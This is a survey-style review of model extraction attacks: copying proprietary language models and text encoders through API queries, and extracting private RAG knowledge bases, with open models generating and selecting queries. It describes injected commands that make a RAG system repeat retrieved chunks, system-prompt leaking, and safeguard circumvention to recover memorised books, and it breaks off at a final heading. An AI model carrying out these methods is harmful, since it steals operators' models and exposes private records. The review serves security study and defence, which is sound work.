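# Open models as query generators and text encoders in model extraction attacks

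## What an extraction attack takes and what the attacker needs

An extraction attack copies an AI model, or the private documents behind an AI service, by sending the service queries and collecting the answers, without breaking into anything. Companies rent out language models through chat windows and programming interfaces (APIs) but keep the weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine every answer, on their own servers. Other companies run assistants that look up passages in a private document store before they answer. Each answer reveals a little about the model or the documents, and hundreds or thousands of well-chosen queries can produce a usable copy. The model or service under attack is called the victim system.

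Few attackers would write thousands of queries by hand, but they can use an open model to generate them. An open model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can download it and run it privately. Attackers can also use open text encoders, which measure how similar two texts are.

### Three targets

When the victim is a language model, the attacker usually wants its behaviour. The attack sends queries $q_1,\dots,q_B$, records the responses $r_1,\dots,r_B$ and trains a second model on the pairs. Following Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, one can write the copy as

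$$M' = \arg\min_{M \in \mathcal{H}} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \mathcal{L}(M(q_i), r_i)$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of models the attacker could train and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far a candidate's output lies from the victim's. The victim's weights appear nowhere in the formula, and the copy may have a different design and a tenth of the size. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines model extraction more narrowly, as learning about a model's architecture and parameters through queries, but it also cites work showing that exact extraction is impossible. What remains within reach is a different model that performs about as well. Zhao and colleagues likewise consider complete recovery of the parameters impractical for models that have billions of them.

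*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to judge such a copy. Capability is how well the copy does on tasks held back from its training, and fidelity is how closely its behaviour matches the victim's. If the copy gets a sum right that the victim gets wrong, its capability is higher and its fidelity is lower.

A commercial text encoder is also worth stealing. An encoder turns a text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers known as the text's embedding, in such a way that texts on similar matters lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

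$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. OpenAI and Cohere sell embeddings through their APIs, and Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) copied both companies' flagship encoders for under $300 in *Can't Hide Behind the API*. They collected the vendors' embeddings for up to 8.7 million search queries and web passages, then trained BERT, a small open text model from 2018, to produce vectors that pointed the same way as the vendors'. On two web-search test sets, the larger copy of Cohere's encoder ranked results as well as the original. Across a broader collection of search tasks, it averaged 47.1 out of 100 for ranking quality, compared with 52.8 for the original.

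The remaining target is the text in a knowledge base, the document store used in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, a language model receives passages from the store before answering a question. The store might hold a hospital's consultation records or a software vendor's internal repair notes. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Connect the Dots* that an attacker who takes enough of the store can pair it with any off-the-shelf language model and open a rival service without copying the victim's model.

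### Attacks that look similar

Several other attacks also work by querying a model, and researchers disagree on which of them count as model extraction. Zhao and colleagues include the recovery of training data. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, classify it separately because it recovers data from a model, whereas model extraction produces another model. Their distinction is more useful here because the two attacks exploit different weaknesses.

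Training-data extraction recovers text that a model memorised during training and holds in its weights. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after circumventing its safeguards, and 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro without having to circumvent any. In a RAG system, the private text is stored outside the model, which receives it only when answering a query, so an attack on the store does not depend on what the model has memorised.

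In membership inference, an attacker who already holds a document tries to find out whether it is in a system's data. The attack used to target training sets. The review *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes its move to document stores, where a system tends to answer more accurately if the document is present. In *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025) needed 30 natural-sounding questions and less than two cents per document. They call data extraction the strictly stronger attack, which is right, because an attacker who extracts a document's text also learns that the document was there.

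Prompt theft targets the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer places before every conversation. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms and got more than 80% of them to reveal their system prompts. Prompt theft overlaps slightly with knowledge-base extraction, because 4.7% of the exposed prompts contained private documents that developers had pasted in.

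Distillation is harder to separate from extraction, because both train one model on the outputs of another. Engineers routinely use distillation to make large models smaller. DistilBERT, for instance, was distilled from the freely available BERT and keeps most of its abilities. Its developers could also train it on BERT's internal states, which an API customer never sees. But the main difference is permission, which is what is in dispute when AI companies accuse competitors of distilling their models on an industrial scale.

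### How a retrieval-augmented system answers

To build a RAG system, the operator cuts documents into passages, or chunks, runs each chunk through a text encoder and stores the embeddings beside the text. When a query arrives, the same encoder embeds it, and the retriever compares the result with every stored embedding and picks the $k$ chunks with the highest cosine similarity. A language model then receives the query and those chunks and writes the answer. Published extraction experiments use values of $k$ from 2 to 20. Many deployed systems add steps, such as rewriting the query before the search, but follow the same basic process.

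In a simple example, a shop's handbook is split into four chunks, and an encoder turns each text into only two numbers (the commercial encoders that Tamber and colleagues copied produce 1,024 and 3,072). The first number can be read as "about money" and the second as "about the warehouse", though the coordinates of a real embedding have no such labels. A customer's query about who approves large refunds gets the embedding (1, 0). A second query, about where to bring returned goods at night, gets (0.6, 0.8).

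| Chunk | Embedding | Cosine with query 1 | Cosine with query 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Refunds above 500 euros need written approval from a manager | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| B: Returned goods earn a refund once the warehouse has checked them | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| C: Night deliveries go to the rear gate | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| D: The gate code changes every Monday | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.80 |

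All these vectors have length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products. For chunk A and the first query, it is 1 × 0.96 + 0 × 0.28 = 0.96. With $k = 2$, the first query retrieves A and B, and the language model uses them to answer, "Refunds above 500 euros need approval from a manager." The second query retrieves B and C, and the model answers, "Drivers arriving after dark should use the back entrance." Chunk B was in both prompts, but none of its content appears in either answer. Neither query retrieved chunk D.

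### What the attacker sees, and for how long

The customer in this example had black-box access, which means seeing only the service's answers, in this case two sentences. Liu and colleagues rule out access to the model's parameters, internal states and next-word probabilities. For RAG systems, Yao and colleagues also rule out access to retrieval scores and document identifiers, so the attacker cannot tell which chunks the system used for an answer, or how many. An encoder sold through an API is easier to extract in this respect, because it returns the full vector that the attacker wants to reproduce.

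Researchers differ on what a "black-box" attacker may know. Yao and colleagues reasonably assume that the attacker knows the store's general topic, since a product page usually reveals it. They separately test an attacker who has to discover the topic with a first query. In *SNAPRAG*, Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026) assume no knowledge of the topic. They also don't consider an earlier attack black-box, because it assumes the attacker knows the victim's text encoder. These assumptions can determine whether an attack works, so a reader comparing two success rates should check them first.

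The other limit is the query budget, the number of queries the attacker can send. Queries cost money, and a long run of them from one account looks suspicious. With RAG systems, the cost comes mostly from the answers. Coşğun and colleagues note that an answer that repeats its retrieved chunks is about as long as those chunks combined, and providers typically charge more for generated text than for input text. In their comparison of model-copying attacks, Liu and colleagues use a default budget of 1,000 queries and vary it between 100 and 10,000.

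A budget of $B$ queries that retrieve $k$ chunks each also limits any attack to at most $kB$ chunks, and to fewer whenever two queries retrieve the same one. *Pirates of the RAG* (Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues, 2024) attacked a test system with 1,000 chunks and $k = 5$, where 200 perfectly chosen queries would have retrieved every chunk. The attack took 4,305 rounds to retrieve 95.9% of them, because most retrievals returned chunks it had already reached. The attacker's main task is to reduce this repetition while seeing only the system's answers.

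### The work on the attacker's side

The attacker needs a way to write queries. A language model trained to follow instructions can do this, even if it is not a strong one. Di Maio and colleagues used the open Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, which runs on a home computer. They also used it to pick out topics from the answers so that the next queries could build on them. Attackers can also work without a language model, either by using a fixed list of questions or, as Coşğun and colleagues do, by generating queries with a search algorithm that swaps words in text they have already taken.

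The attacker must also compare texts, to check whether a returned passage is a slightly reworded copy of an earlier one and whether the next query is too close to the last. For this the attacker uses an open text encoder, which maps every stolen passage and planned query to a vector in the same space. It need not be the victim system's encoder, because the two only have to produce roughly the same similarities between texts. Di Maio and colleagues used an encoder that none of their three victims used, and Coşğun and colleagues assume that the attacker's encoder differs from the victim's.

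To copy a model, the attacker also needs starting weights for the copy. Training a language model from scratch takes far more text than any query budget will provide, so the attacker starts with an open model already trained on the language and adjusts it to the victim's responses. The open model has to be of the same general kind as the victim, such as a language model for copying a language model or an encoder like BERT for copying an encoder. Its weights must be downloadable, because the attacker is going to change them. Liu and colleagues train Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on the answers of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. The two models come from the same family, which may well make the copying easier than it would be against a proprietary model of unknown design.

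### Coverage and extraction rate

Attacks on knowledge bases need a measure of success, and there are two in common use. Coverage is the share of the knowledge base that the attacker's queries caused the system to retrieve at least once. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of all chunks and $\mathcal{D}_k(q_t)$ the set that query $q_t$ retrieves, then after $B$ queries

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{t=1}^{B} \mathcal{D}_k(q_t)\right|}{|\mathcal{D}|}$$

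The extraction rate is the share of chunks that the attacker recovered nearly word for word. Researchers mostly measure how close the match is with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed. The common form of the score is twice the length of that series divided by the combined length of the two texts. Di Maio and colleagues count a chunk as leaked if it scores 0.5 or higher.

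In the shop's handbook, the two queries retrieved chunks A, B and C, so coverage is three quarters, but the extraction rate is only one quarter. The first answer repeats chunk A with one word missing and scores 2 × 9 / (10 + 9), or 0.95. Nothing from chunk B appeared in either answer. The second answer shares only the word "the" with chunk C and scores 0.13. The attacker now knows where drivers go at night, but the extraction rate does not count this. In explicit extraction, attackers add an injected command, which is text that tells the victim's language model to repeat its retrieved chunks, and the extraction rate is a fair measure of what they took. In implicit extraction, they ask ordinary questions and gather the content from the answers, so a word-for-word measure will understate what they took. Coverage overstates it, because it includes chunks like B that the attacker never saw in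 any form.

The gap also appears in real experiments. On one of the three systems that Di Maio and colleagues attacked, coverage reached 89.8% and the extraction rate 78.8%; on another the two were practically equal. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, measure retrieval and reproduction separately because an attack may retrieve much of the store while the language model repeats little of it. Unlike coverage, their retrieval score divides the number of distinct chunks retrieved by the total number of retrievals, including repeats. After two queries to the handbook, both measures are 75%. A third query that retrieved A and B again would leave coverage unchanged but lower the retrieval score to 50%, so percentages from the two kinds of study cannot be compared directly.

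Only the owner of the victim system can calculate any of these figures. An attacker does not know how large the knowledge base is and, as Coşğun and colleagues observe, cannot measure the true extraction rate during the attack. The attacker can see only the text stolen so far and whether the latest answer added anything new to it.

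## Generating queries to copy a proprietary model

To copy a model, an attacker produces inputs, collects the victim's outputs, trains a second model on the pairs and measures how closely the two models agree. Published attacks all collect outputs in much the same way, but they differ in where the inputs come from and, to a lesser degree, in how they use the outputs in training. An attacker without the victim's training data needs another source of inputs. An open model can help provide them, although the earliest attacks on language models did not use one.

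Agreement is easy to define when the victim sorts texts into categories. If $V(x)$ is the victim's label for a test input $x$ and $M'(x)$ is the copy's, then over a test set $X$

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\left[V(x) = M'(x)\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the labels match and 0 if they differ. Accuracy, which measures capability rather than fidelity, has the same formula with the correct label in place of the victim's. Suppose there are two possible labels, the victim gets 90 of 100 texts right and the copy gets 85. If the copy repeats all ten of the victim's mistakes and adds five of its own, agreement is 95%. If they never err on the same text, it is 75%.

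Two good free-text answers seldom match word for word, so researchers often compare them with BERTScore. It uses embeddings from an open encoder to pair each word of one text with the most similar word of the other, then combines the similarities into one score.

### Random words and public text

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* that the queries need not make sense. They built four victim models by fine-tuning BERT, which means training the open model further on examples of a single task. They attacked these models with queries made of words drawn at random from a Wikipedia vocabulary, using a few rules to match the format of the task. For tasks that compare two sentences, they made the second sentence by replacing three words of the first. For answering questions about a passage, they formed each question by taking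 words from the passage, putting a question word in front and adding a question mark. In another version, they applied the same rules to real Wikipedia text.

| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Victim | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
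| Finding an answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Answering yes or no about a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | training failed | 66.8 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except in the third row, where partly correct answers earn partial credit. The costs are estimates based on Google's price list, because the researchers attacked their own models. The 66.8% in the last row is a weak result, since always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%. Using fifty times as many queries, at a cost of about $516, raised the score to 72.7%. Hiding the victim's probabilities hardly helped the defender. When the victim returned only its top label, the copies trained on Wikipedia text scored less than one percentage point lower.

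Random words work as queries, but many are wasted. Krishna and colleagues trained five question-answering victims that differed only in their random starting point. The victims' answers had an overlap score of 96.9 on the original training questions, 53.0 on questions made from Wikipedia text, and 41.2 on random words. Much of a victim's output on nonsense is therefore specific to that one model, and learning it doesn't help a copy do the task. Queries on which the five victims agreed trained better copies. The attack compensated for the wasted queries by using more of them. With a tenth as many, the film-review copy trained on random words fell to 75.9% accuracy, while the one trained on Wikipedia text still reached 89.6%.

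The open model in this attack, BERT, supplied the copy's starting weights but did not generate the queries. Krishna and colleagues thought the attack was feasible only because developers had begun building products on pretrained models like it.

*MeaeQ* (Dai, Lv et al., 2023) selects queries for budgets of a few hundred, where waste matters more. Random Wikipedia sentences work poorly for copying a hate-speech detector because hardly any of them resemble hate speech. One label can outnumber the other by 30 to 1, which leaves the copy little to learn from. MeaeQ both filters and embeds the sentences with an open model, a version of BART trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. To find relevant queries, the attacker pairs each Wikipedia sentence with a short statement of the victim's topic and keeps the sentence if BART gives a high probability that the statement follows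 from it. The same model then turns the remaining sentences into embeddings. To avoid near-duplicate queries, a clustering algorithm divides the embeddings into as many groups as there are queries in the budget, and the attacker sends the sentence nearest the centre of each group.

With 191 queries to the hate-speech detector, MeaeQ's copy agreed with the victim on 75.8% of test texts. Random sentences gave 45.2% in all ten runs, probably because the copy had learned to give every text the same label. The next-best method, at 53.2%, was active learning, which repeatedly retrains the copy and picks the sentences on which its predictions are least certain. With 574 queries, active learning reached 78.7% and MeaeQ 81.0%. For a victim that sorted news by topic, MeaeQ led by less than one point even at the smallest budget. Dai and colleagues suggest that this is because many Wikipedia articles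 already read like news. Careful selection helps most when the budget is small and the available public text is unlike what the victim normally receives.

### Questions written by a language model

A chat model accepts any request, so an attacker who wants to copy more than one narrow skill needs varied instructions. Self-Instruct, a 2022 method, generates such instructions for ordinary training. It starts with a small set of examples, prompts a language model to write more like them, and feeds the new ones back in as examples. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used this approach to turn ten trivia questions into 6,000, using ChatGPT both to generate the queries and as the model to copy.

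*Magpie* (2024) generates queries without the examples. Chat models are trained on transcripts in which a marker opens the user's turn. Given only that marker, a model writes a plausible user question, which it can then answer. Models fine-tuned on no more than 400,000 of these question-answer pairs outperformed the developers' official versions, which had used over ten million examples. The fine-tuned models were weaker at reasoning, because few of the generated instructions required it. An attacker who sent such questions to a victim model would face the same problem, because a generator without further guidance mostly writes typical questions, and the copy would learn little about the victim's other abilities.

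In *How Vulnerable Are Edge LLMs?*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether an open model writes better queries than an attacker could download. Their victim was a compressed version of the open model Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. A small open encoder embedded the instructions in a public dataset, and a clustering algorithm sorted them into 100 groups. For each group, a larger open model, Qwen3-30B, received examples and wrote ten new instructions. The researchers sent the resulting 1,000 queries to the victim and trained a copy with 1.7 billion parameters on the answers. For comparison, they trained another copy on the victim's answers to 1,000 instructions from the dataset.

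The reported gain from using generated queries varies. In the main comparison, the copy trained on generated queries has a BERTScore of 84.35 and the one trained on dataset queries has 77.97, a gain of 6.4 points. In the fuller results, the copy trained on dataset queries scores 83.75, which reduces the gain to 0.6 points. An experiment with 500 queries and a slightly different copy found a gain of just under 3 points. For 1,000 queries, the 0.6-point gain seems more plausible than the 6.4-point one, because the copy scored about 81.4 before any training, and training on a thousand sensible instructions should not have made it worse.

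The victim scores only 84.2 on the same measure, so the score apparently reflects closeness to the dataset's reference answers, not to the victim's. The query generator, Qwen3-30B, is also newer than the victim, Qwen2.5-7B, and has four times as many parameters, so an attacker who can run it has little reason to copy the victim. The experiment supports the idea that generated queries can be more varied than sampled ones, but it does not show that a weak open model can write good questions for a much stronger victim.

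The gain can be far larger where suitable public inputs are scarce. In *StolenLoRA*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) attacked image classifiers that recognise categories such as bird species, flowers and dishes. Developers typically build such a classifier by training a small add-on, known as a LoRA, for an open vision model, without changing the model's original weights. The attacker knows only the names of the categories. A language model expands each name into many descriptions that vary the background, angle and lighting, and the open image generator Stable Diffusion turns these into pictures, which the attacker sends to the victim. The table shows the copy's accuracy, in per cent, for the simplest form of this attack and for one that picks from existing images, each using 10,000 queries.

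| Victim's task | Same open vision model: existing images | Same open vision model: generated images | Different open vision model: existing images | Different open vision model: generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 71.0 | 75.4 | 6.8 | 45.7 |
| Flowers | 76.2 | 93.7 | 14.2 | 59.3 |
| Dishes | 82.5 | 79.0 | 14.5 | 43.2 |

Generated images helped most when the attacker had guessed the victim's underlying model wrongly, and for dishes they did slightly worse than existing images when the guess was right. The guess mattered more than the choice of images. With existing images, the bird classifier's copy scored 64 points lower when the attacker started from the wrong vision model. The paper's abstract gives a success rate (the copy's accuracy as a share of the victim's) of up to 96.6% "even in cross-backbone scenarios", meaning with a different underlying model. But the detailed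 results give that figure only for the same underlying model. With a different one, the best result is 76.1%.

### Copying a chat model

The best-known attacks on chat models do not use an open model to write queries. Model Leeching, from 2023, starts with an existing dataset. According to *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025), the attacker designs and tests prompts for the task, runs the dataset through the victim model and trains a copy on the responses. The attacker can then search the copy for weaknesses without restriction and try them on the original.

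LoRD changes the training instead. Ordinary training raises the probability that the copy will produce the victim's exact words. In LoRD, the copy also generates its own candidate answers and is trained on pairs of answers, with the victim's response helping to determine which is better. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) reported in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* that on PiQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, LoRD reached its best score with about 87% fewer queries than ordinary training. They drew the queries at random from a dataset, so the saving did not come from choosing better queries.

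*Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attack, QEDKS, which generates its questions during the attack and uses open models to decide which to send. It aims to copy a victim model's knowledge of a specialist field without giving the attacker a list of the field's terms. The attacker starts with general prompts, extracts specialist terms from the victim's answers and puts each term into four kinds of question, about its definition, its types, its function and the larger whole it belongs to. To help set the order, the attacker has the half-trained copy answer the waiting questions and sends the victim the one on which the copy's answer has the highest perplexity, meaning that the copy assigned low probabilities to its own words.

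The attacker also used Sentence-BERT, an open text encoder, to choose queries. If the copy's answer and the victim's had a low cosine similarity, the attacker asked the victim to explain the error. If neighbouring sentences in the victim's answer were far apart in meaning, the attacker split the answer up and asked a follow-up question about each part. At intervals, the attacker clustered recent answers to find the topic that had received the least attention, and moved a question on it to the front of the queue.

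The victim was GPT-4.1 and the budget was 500 queries. As a baseline, the researchers implemented Model Leeching with 500 questions from public datasets, which makes this a fair test of generated questions against downloaded ones. These are the accuracies, in per cent, when the copy started from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

| Test | Before training | Public questions | QEDKS | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
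| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 49.0 | 58.1 | 62.0 | 75.5 |
| Questions on biomedical abstracts (PubMedQA) | 55.3 | 74.3 | 74.9 | 80.1 |
| Relations between chemicals and proteins (ChemProt) | 24.7 | 44.7 | 43.1 | 64.9 |
| Federal Reserve policy statements (FOMC) | 41.0 | 48.5 | 54.0 | 67.1 |
| Financial headlines (HeadLine) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 83.9 | 88.3 |
| Sentiment in financial news (FPB) | 65.9 | 66.7 | 68.8 | 73.0 |

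QEDKS beat the public questions on five of the six tests, by 2.3 points on average. With Gemma 2, an open model from Google, as the starting point, it beat them on all six, by an average of 4 points. These gains are small compared with those from the public questions themselves. Training on the public questions had already raised Llama's scores by nearly 10 points on average. The clustering contributed little. Removing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on the medical exam and 0.6 on the Federal Reserve statements, while removing the follow-up questions lowered it by 2.9 and 1.8.

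The advantage disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared six attacks using the same victim and starting model, with 1,000 queries each. The simplest attack took questions from a fixed public pool and trained on the victim's answers. Its copy averaged 61.1% over six tests of knowledge and reasoning, against 59.1% for QEDKS and 57.4% for LoRD. More elaborate training did not reliably help either, and LoRD's large saving on PiQA did not produce a better copy here.

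The comparison favoured the fixed pool, which contained questions from the same datasets as five of the six tests, though not the test questions themselves. On the remaining test, TruthfulQA, QEDKS had the highest score of all six attacks, 33.9% against 31.8% for the simple attack. The margin is small, and LoRD, using questions from the pool, came within half a point of QEDKS. Still, the result is consistent with what Dai and colleagues found for classifiers. Writing new questions adds little if an attacker can download ones similar to those the copied model will need to answer.

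A larger query budget did not make the weaker attacks effective either. Liu and colleagues repeated four of them with 100 and 10,000 queries. Accuracy hardly changed for the simple attack and fell for QEDKS and Model Leeching.

An attacker can also get topics from the victim model. *MapSteal* (Li, Zhang and Dong, 2026) tests such an attack on GPT-4.1. Every query asks for an answer and for suggestions about what to ask next. Fixed rules discard invalid and duplicate suggestions and turn the others into questions. A question about diagnosing multiple sclerosis might lead to one about the same disease during pregnancy. The attack uses no open model to write or choose queries, and it does not use the copy until all the answers have been collected.

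The researchers had a good reason for leaving the copy out. In a preliminary test, an open model correctly answered 129 of 179 medical questions it had previously got wrong, once the questions were reworded. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence of missing knowledge, and an attack that follows the copy's mistakes, as QEDKS does, may use queries on material the copy has already learned. With about 500 question-answer pairs, MapSteal had the highest average accuracy in 12 of 18 combinations of starting model and test. Its lead over QEDKS was often about one point, and QEDKS scored higher on several of the cybersecurity tests.

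### Copying a text encoder

An attacker who wants to copy a commercial text encoder has less need of clever questions, because every answer is the full vector that the copy must learn to produce. Varied text in large amounts will do. Tamber and colleagues used MS MARCO, a public collection of search queries and web passages, and trained BERT to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos(v_j, c_j)$$

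Here $v_j$ is the vendor's embedding of text $j$ and $c_j$ is the copy's. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the two vectors in every pair point the same way. BERT's vectors have 768 or 1,024 numbers, depending on the model's size, and OpenAI's have 3,072, so an extra layer converts the copy's vectors to the vendor's length during training. The layer could be dropped afterwards, because searches with the shorter vectors worked about as well. The researchers also tried a loss that pulls matching embeddings together and pushes those of different texts apart. It did worse, with an average ranking score of 47.1 at best, against 52.1 for the plain cosine loss.

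The queries cost less than the training. Embedding the whole collection cost about $88 at OpenAI and $68 at Cohere, or roughly a thousandth of a cent per text. Training the larger copy took 268 hours on one rented GPU and cost about $198. On two web-search test sets, the copy of OpenAI's encoder averaged 68.8 for ranking quality, compared with 71.7 for the original. On the broader collection of search tasks, it averaged 46.7, compared with 52.5 for the original, a gap similar to Cohere's.

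Cohere's encoder was nonetheless easier to copy. A small copy of it trained on only 100,000 texts scored 67.5 on the web-search sets. An equally small copy of OpenAI's encoder scored 59.4 with the same number of texts and only 64.9 with 400,000. Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere built its product on a version of BERT, because the company has published a tokenizer from the BERT family. If so, the copy and the victim had nearly the same starting point. Cohere had also published its embeddings of the MS MARCO passages for researchers to use, so an attacker could have obtained much of the training data for free.

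The copies are most accurate when they embed only the search queries and Cohere's encoder embeds the documents. With the larger copy used this way, ranking quality on the broad collection was 51.9, compared with 52.8 for Cohere's encoder alone. A customer whose documents already have Cohere embeddings could therefore stop paying Cohere to embed new queries, with little loss of quality.

*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) points out that the attack assumes the attacker can see the vectors and has unlimited use of the API. Neither is true of an encoder inside a RAG system, where the vectors never leave the operator's servers.

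### What a copy learns

In early 2023 several groups released open chat models trained on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed that their models nearly matched it. To check this, Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of conversations that users had posted online and other public examples of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of the best copy's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. Yet on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the copies did no better than the same models before fine-tuning, and sometimes did worse. The larger LLaMA's score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, fell from 20 to 15 after fine-tuning, while ChatGPT scored 31.

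The copies learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, and the copy trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. Two ChatGPT answers to the same question match in this respect only 83% of the time, so the copy matched ChatGPT almost as often as ChatGPT matched itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Raters without expert knowledge mistook fluent, confident but wrong answers for good ones. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model acquires its abilities in pretraining and that a modest amount of imitation training mainly teaches it to use the abilities it already has.

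The paper's claim is narrower than its title suggests, because it concerns imitating a model across all tasks. Training the larger LLaMA instead on the 6,000 generated trivia questions raised its Natural Questions score from 20 to 27, which closed more than half of the gap to ChatGPT.

The 2026 results confirm that exception. With 500 queries about one field, QEDKS closed between 41% and 79% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4.1 on each of the six tests. The training probably taught the copy to apply knowledge it already had and to answer in the form the tests required, since 500 answers seem too few to teach it that much medicine or finance. Gudibande and colleagues would explain the gains the same way.

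They also argued that starting from a better model helps more than further imitation, and the MapSteal experiments support this. Before any training, Qwen3.5 scored 36.1% on the medical exam with 2 billion parameters and 62.1% with 4 billion, a difference of 26 points. Training on MapSteal's 500 question-answer pairs added 9.5 points to the smaller model's score and 4.6 to the larger model's. The untrained 4-billion model also did as well as the Llama copy in the QEDKS study, which has twice as many parameters and was trained on GPT-4.1's answers. The two studies may score the exam differently, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that progress in open models can give an attacker abilities that an earlier attack had to extract.

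Style does not always transfer more easily than ability. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the Model Leeching copy was almost exactly as accurate as the best one, at 61.05%, but its answers resembled the victim's least of all six. Its BERTScore was 0.07, on a scale adjusted so that chance similarity is about zero, against 0.34 for the simple attack. Model Leeching strips each response down to the answer before training, so the copy is not trained on the victim's phrasing. With 10,000 queries, the simple attack also kept its accuracy while its resemblance to the victim dropped sharply. What a copy learns depends on its training data, and in 2023 attackers trained on whole conversations.

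Gudibande and colleagues' commercial conclusion has held up better. They argued that a company is fairly safe from imitation if it has pretrained a much stronger model than anyone can download, but not if it has only fine-tuned a public model on private data. The bird and flower classifiers were fine-tuned public models, and an attacker who started from the same public model copied them far more accurately than one who started from another. Magpie's results also fit this conclusion, since they show how cheaply someone with a good pretrained model can match a developer's fine-tuning.

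It is still unclear whether imitation could transfer a leading model's full range of abilities. Gudibande and colleagues thought this would require an extremely large and diverse set of answers, closer in size to the data used for pretraining. The 2026 experiments on chat models used between 100 and 10,000 queries, too few to test that idea or to show how much the developers behind the industrial-scale campaigns reported that year gained.

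## Using a small open model to question a knowledge base

In explicit extraction, a query has to make the retriever return chunks that the attacker does not have yet and make the victim's language model repeat them. The injected command causes the repetition and can stay much the same from query to query. The rest of the query determines which chunks are returned, and the published attacks differ most in how they choose it. This choice matters more than it does in copying a model, because retrieving the same chunk again gives the attacker nothing new.

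The first attacks, in early 2024, used fixed lists of queries. In later attacks, a small open language model writes each query based on the earlier answers.

### Fixed lists

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, attacked two test systems, one holding 200,000 conversations between patients and doctors and the other 500,000 emails from Enron. They built their queries by adding an injected command to each of 250 random passages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Every query retrieved two chunks, so each attack retrieved 500, but these included only 331 different conversations and 452 different emails. Random retrieval from stores this large would be expected to produce less than one repeat, whereas the attack on the medical system produced 169.

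A random web passage usually has little to do with medicine, so it lies far from every conversation in the store, and the few conversations nearest to it are probably nearest to many other web passages too. When Zeng and colleagues sent queries that each named a disease, they retrieved 445 different conversations instead of 331. For the emails, they tried stock phrases that typically come before a phone number. These phrases suited the store but resembled one another, and the count fell from 452 to 322.

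The injected command adds to the repetition. Every query contains the same command, which makes their embeddings more similar, and a longer command has a stronger effect because it makes up more of the query. In the researchers' comparison, queries with the longest command retrieved the fewest different chunks. Queries with no command retrieved a wider range, but the model repeated little of the retrieved text.

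In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how faithfully models repeat the text they retrieve. They sent 230 questions from WikiQA, a public question dataset, to systems whose knowledge bases held only Wikipedia articles newer than the questions. They chose outdated questions to show that an attacker doesn't need to know anything about the knowledge base. Models of that period were easily made to repeat retrieved text, with Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) scoring 80 out of 100 on ROUGE-L and Qwen1.5 (72 billion) scoring 99.

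Extracting the whole store was harder. The same researchers attacked two GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that developers customise by uploading files. They had each GPT write 100 questions about its own contents and used these as queries. The attack recovered 41.7% of the first Harry Potter novel but only 3.2% of a collection of Wikipedia articles. Most of that difference comes from size, since the novel has 77,000 words and the collection has 1,569,000. The attack extracted roughly 32,000 words from the novel and 50,000 from the articles.

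Repetition still considerably reduced the amount of new text the attacker extracted. In a separate test on 25 other GPTs, each query had yielded about 750 words on average. At that rate, 100 queries without overlap would have extracted nearly the whole novel. Some queries retrieved overlapping passages, and others may have retrieved text from the other six Harry Potter books, which were in the same store. An attacker with a fixed list cannot adjust its queries to avoid these problems, because the list is complete before the first answer arrives.

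### Continuing the stolen text

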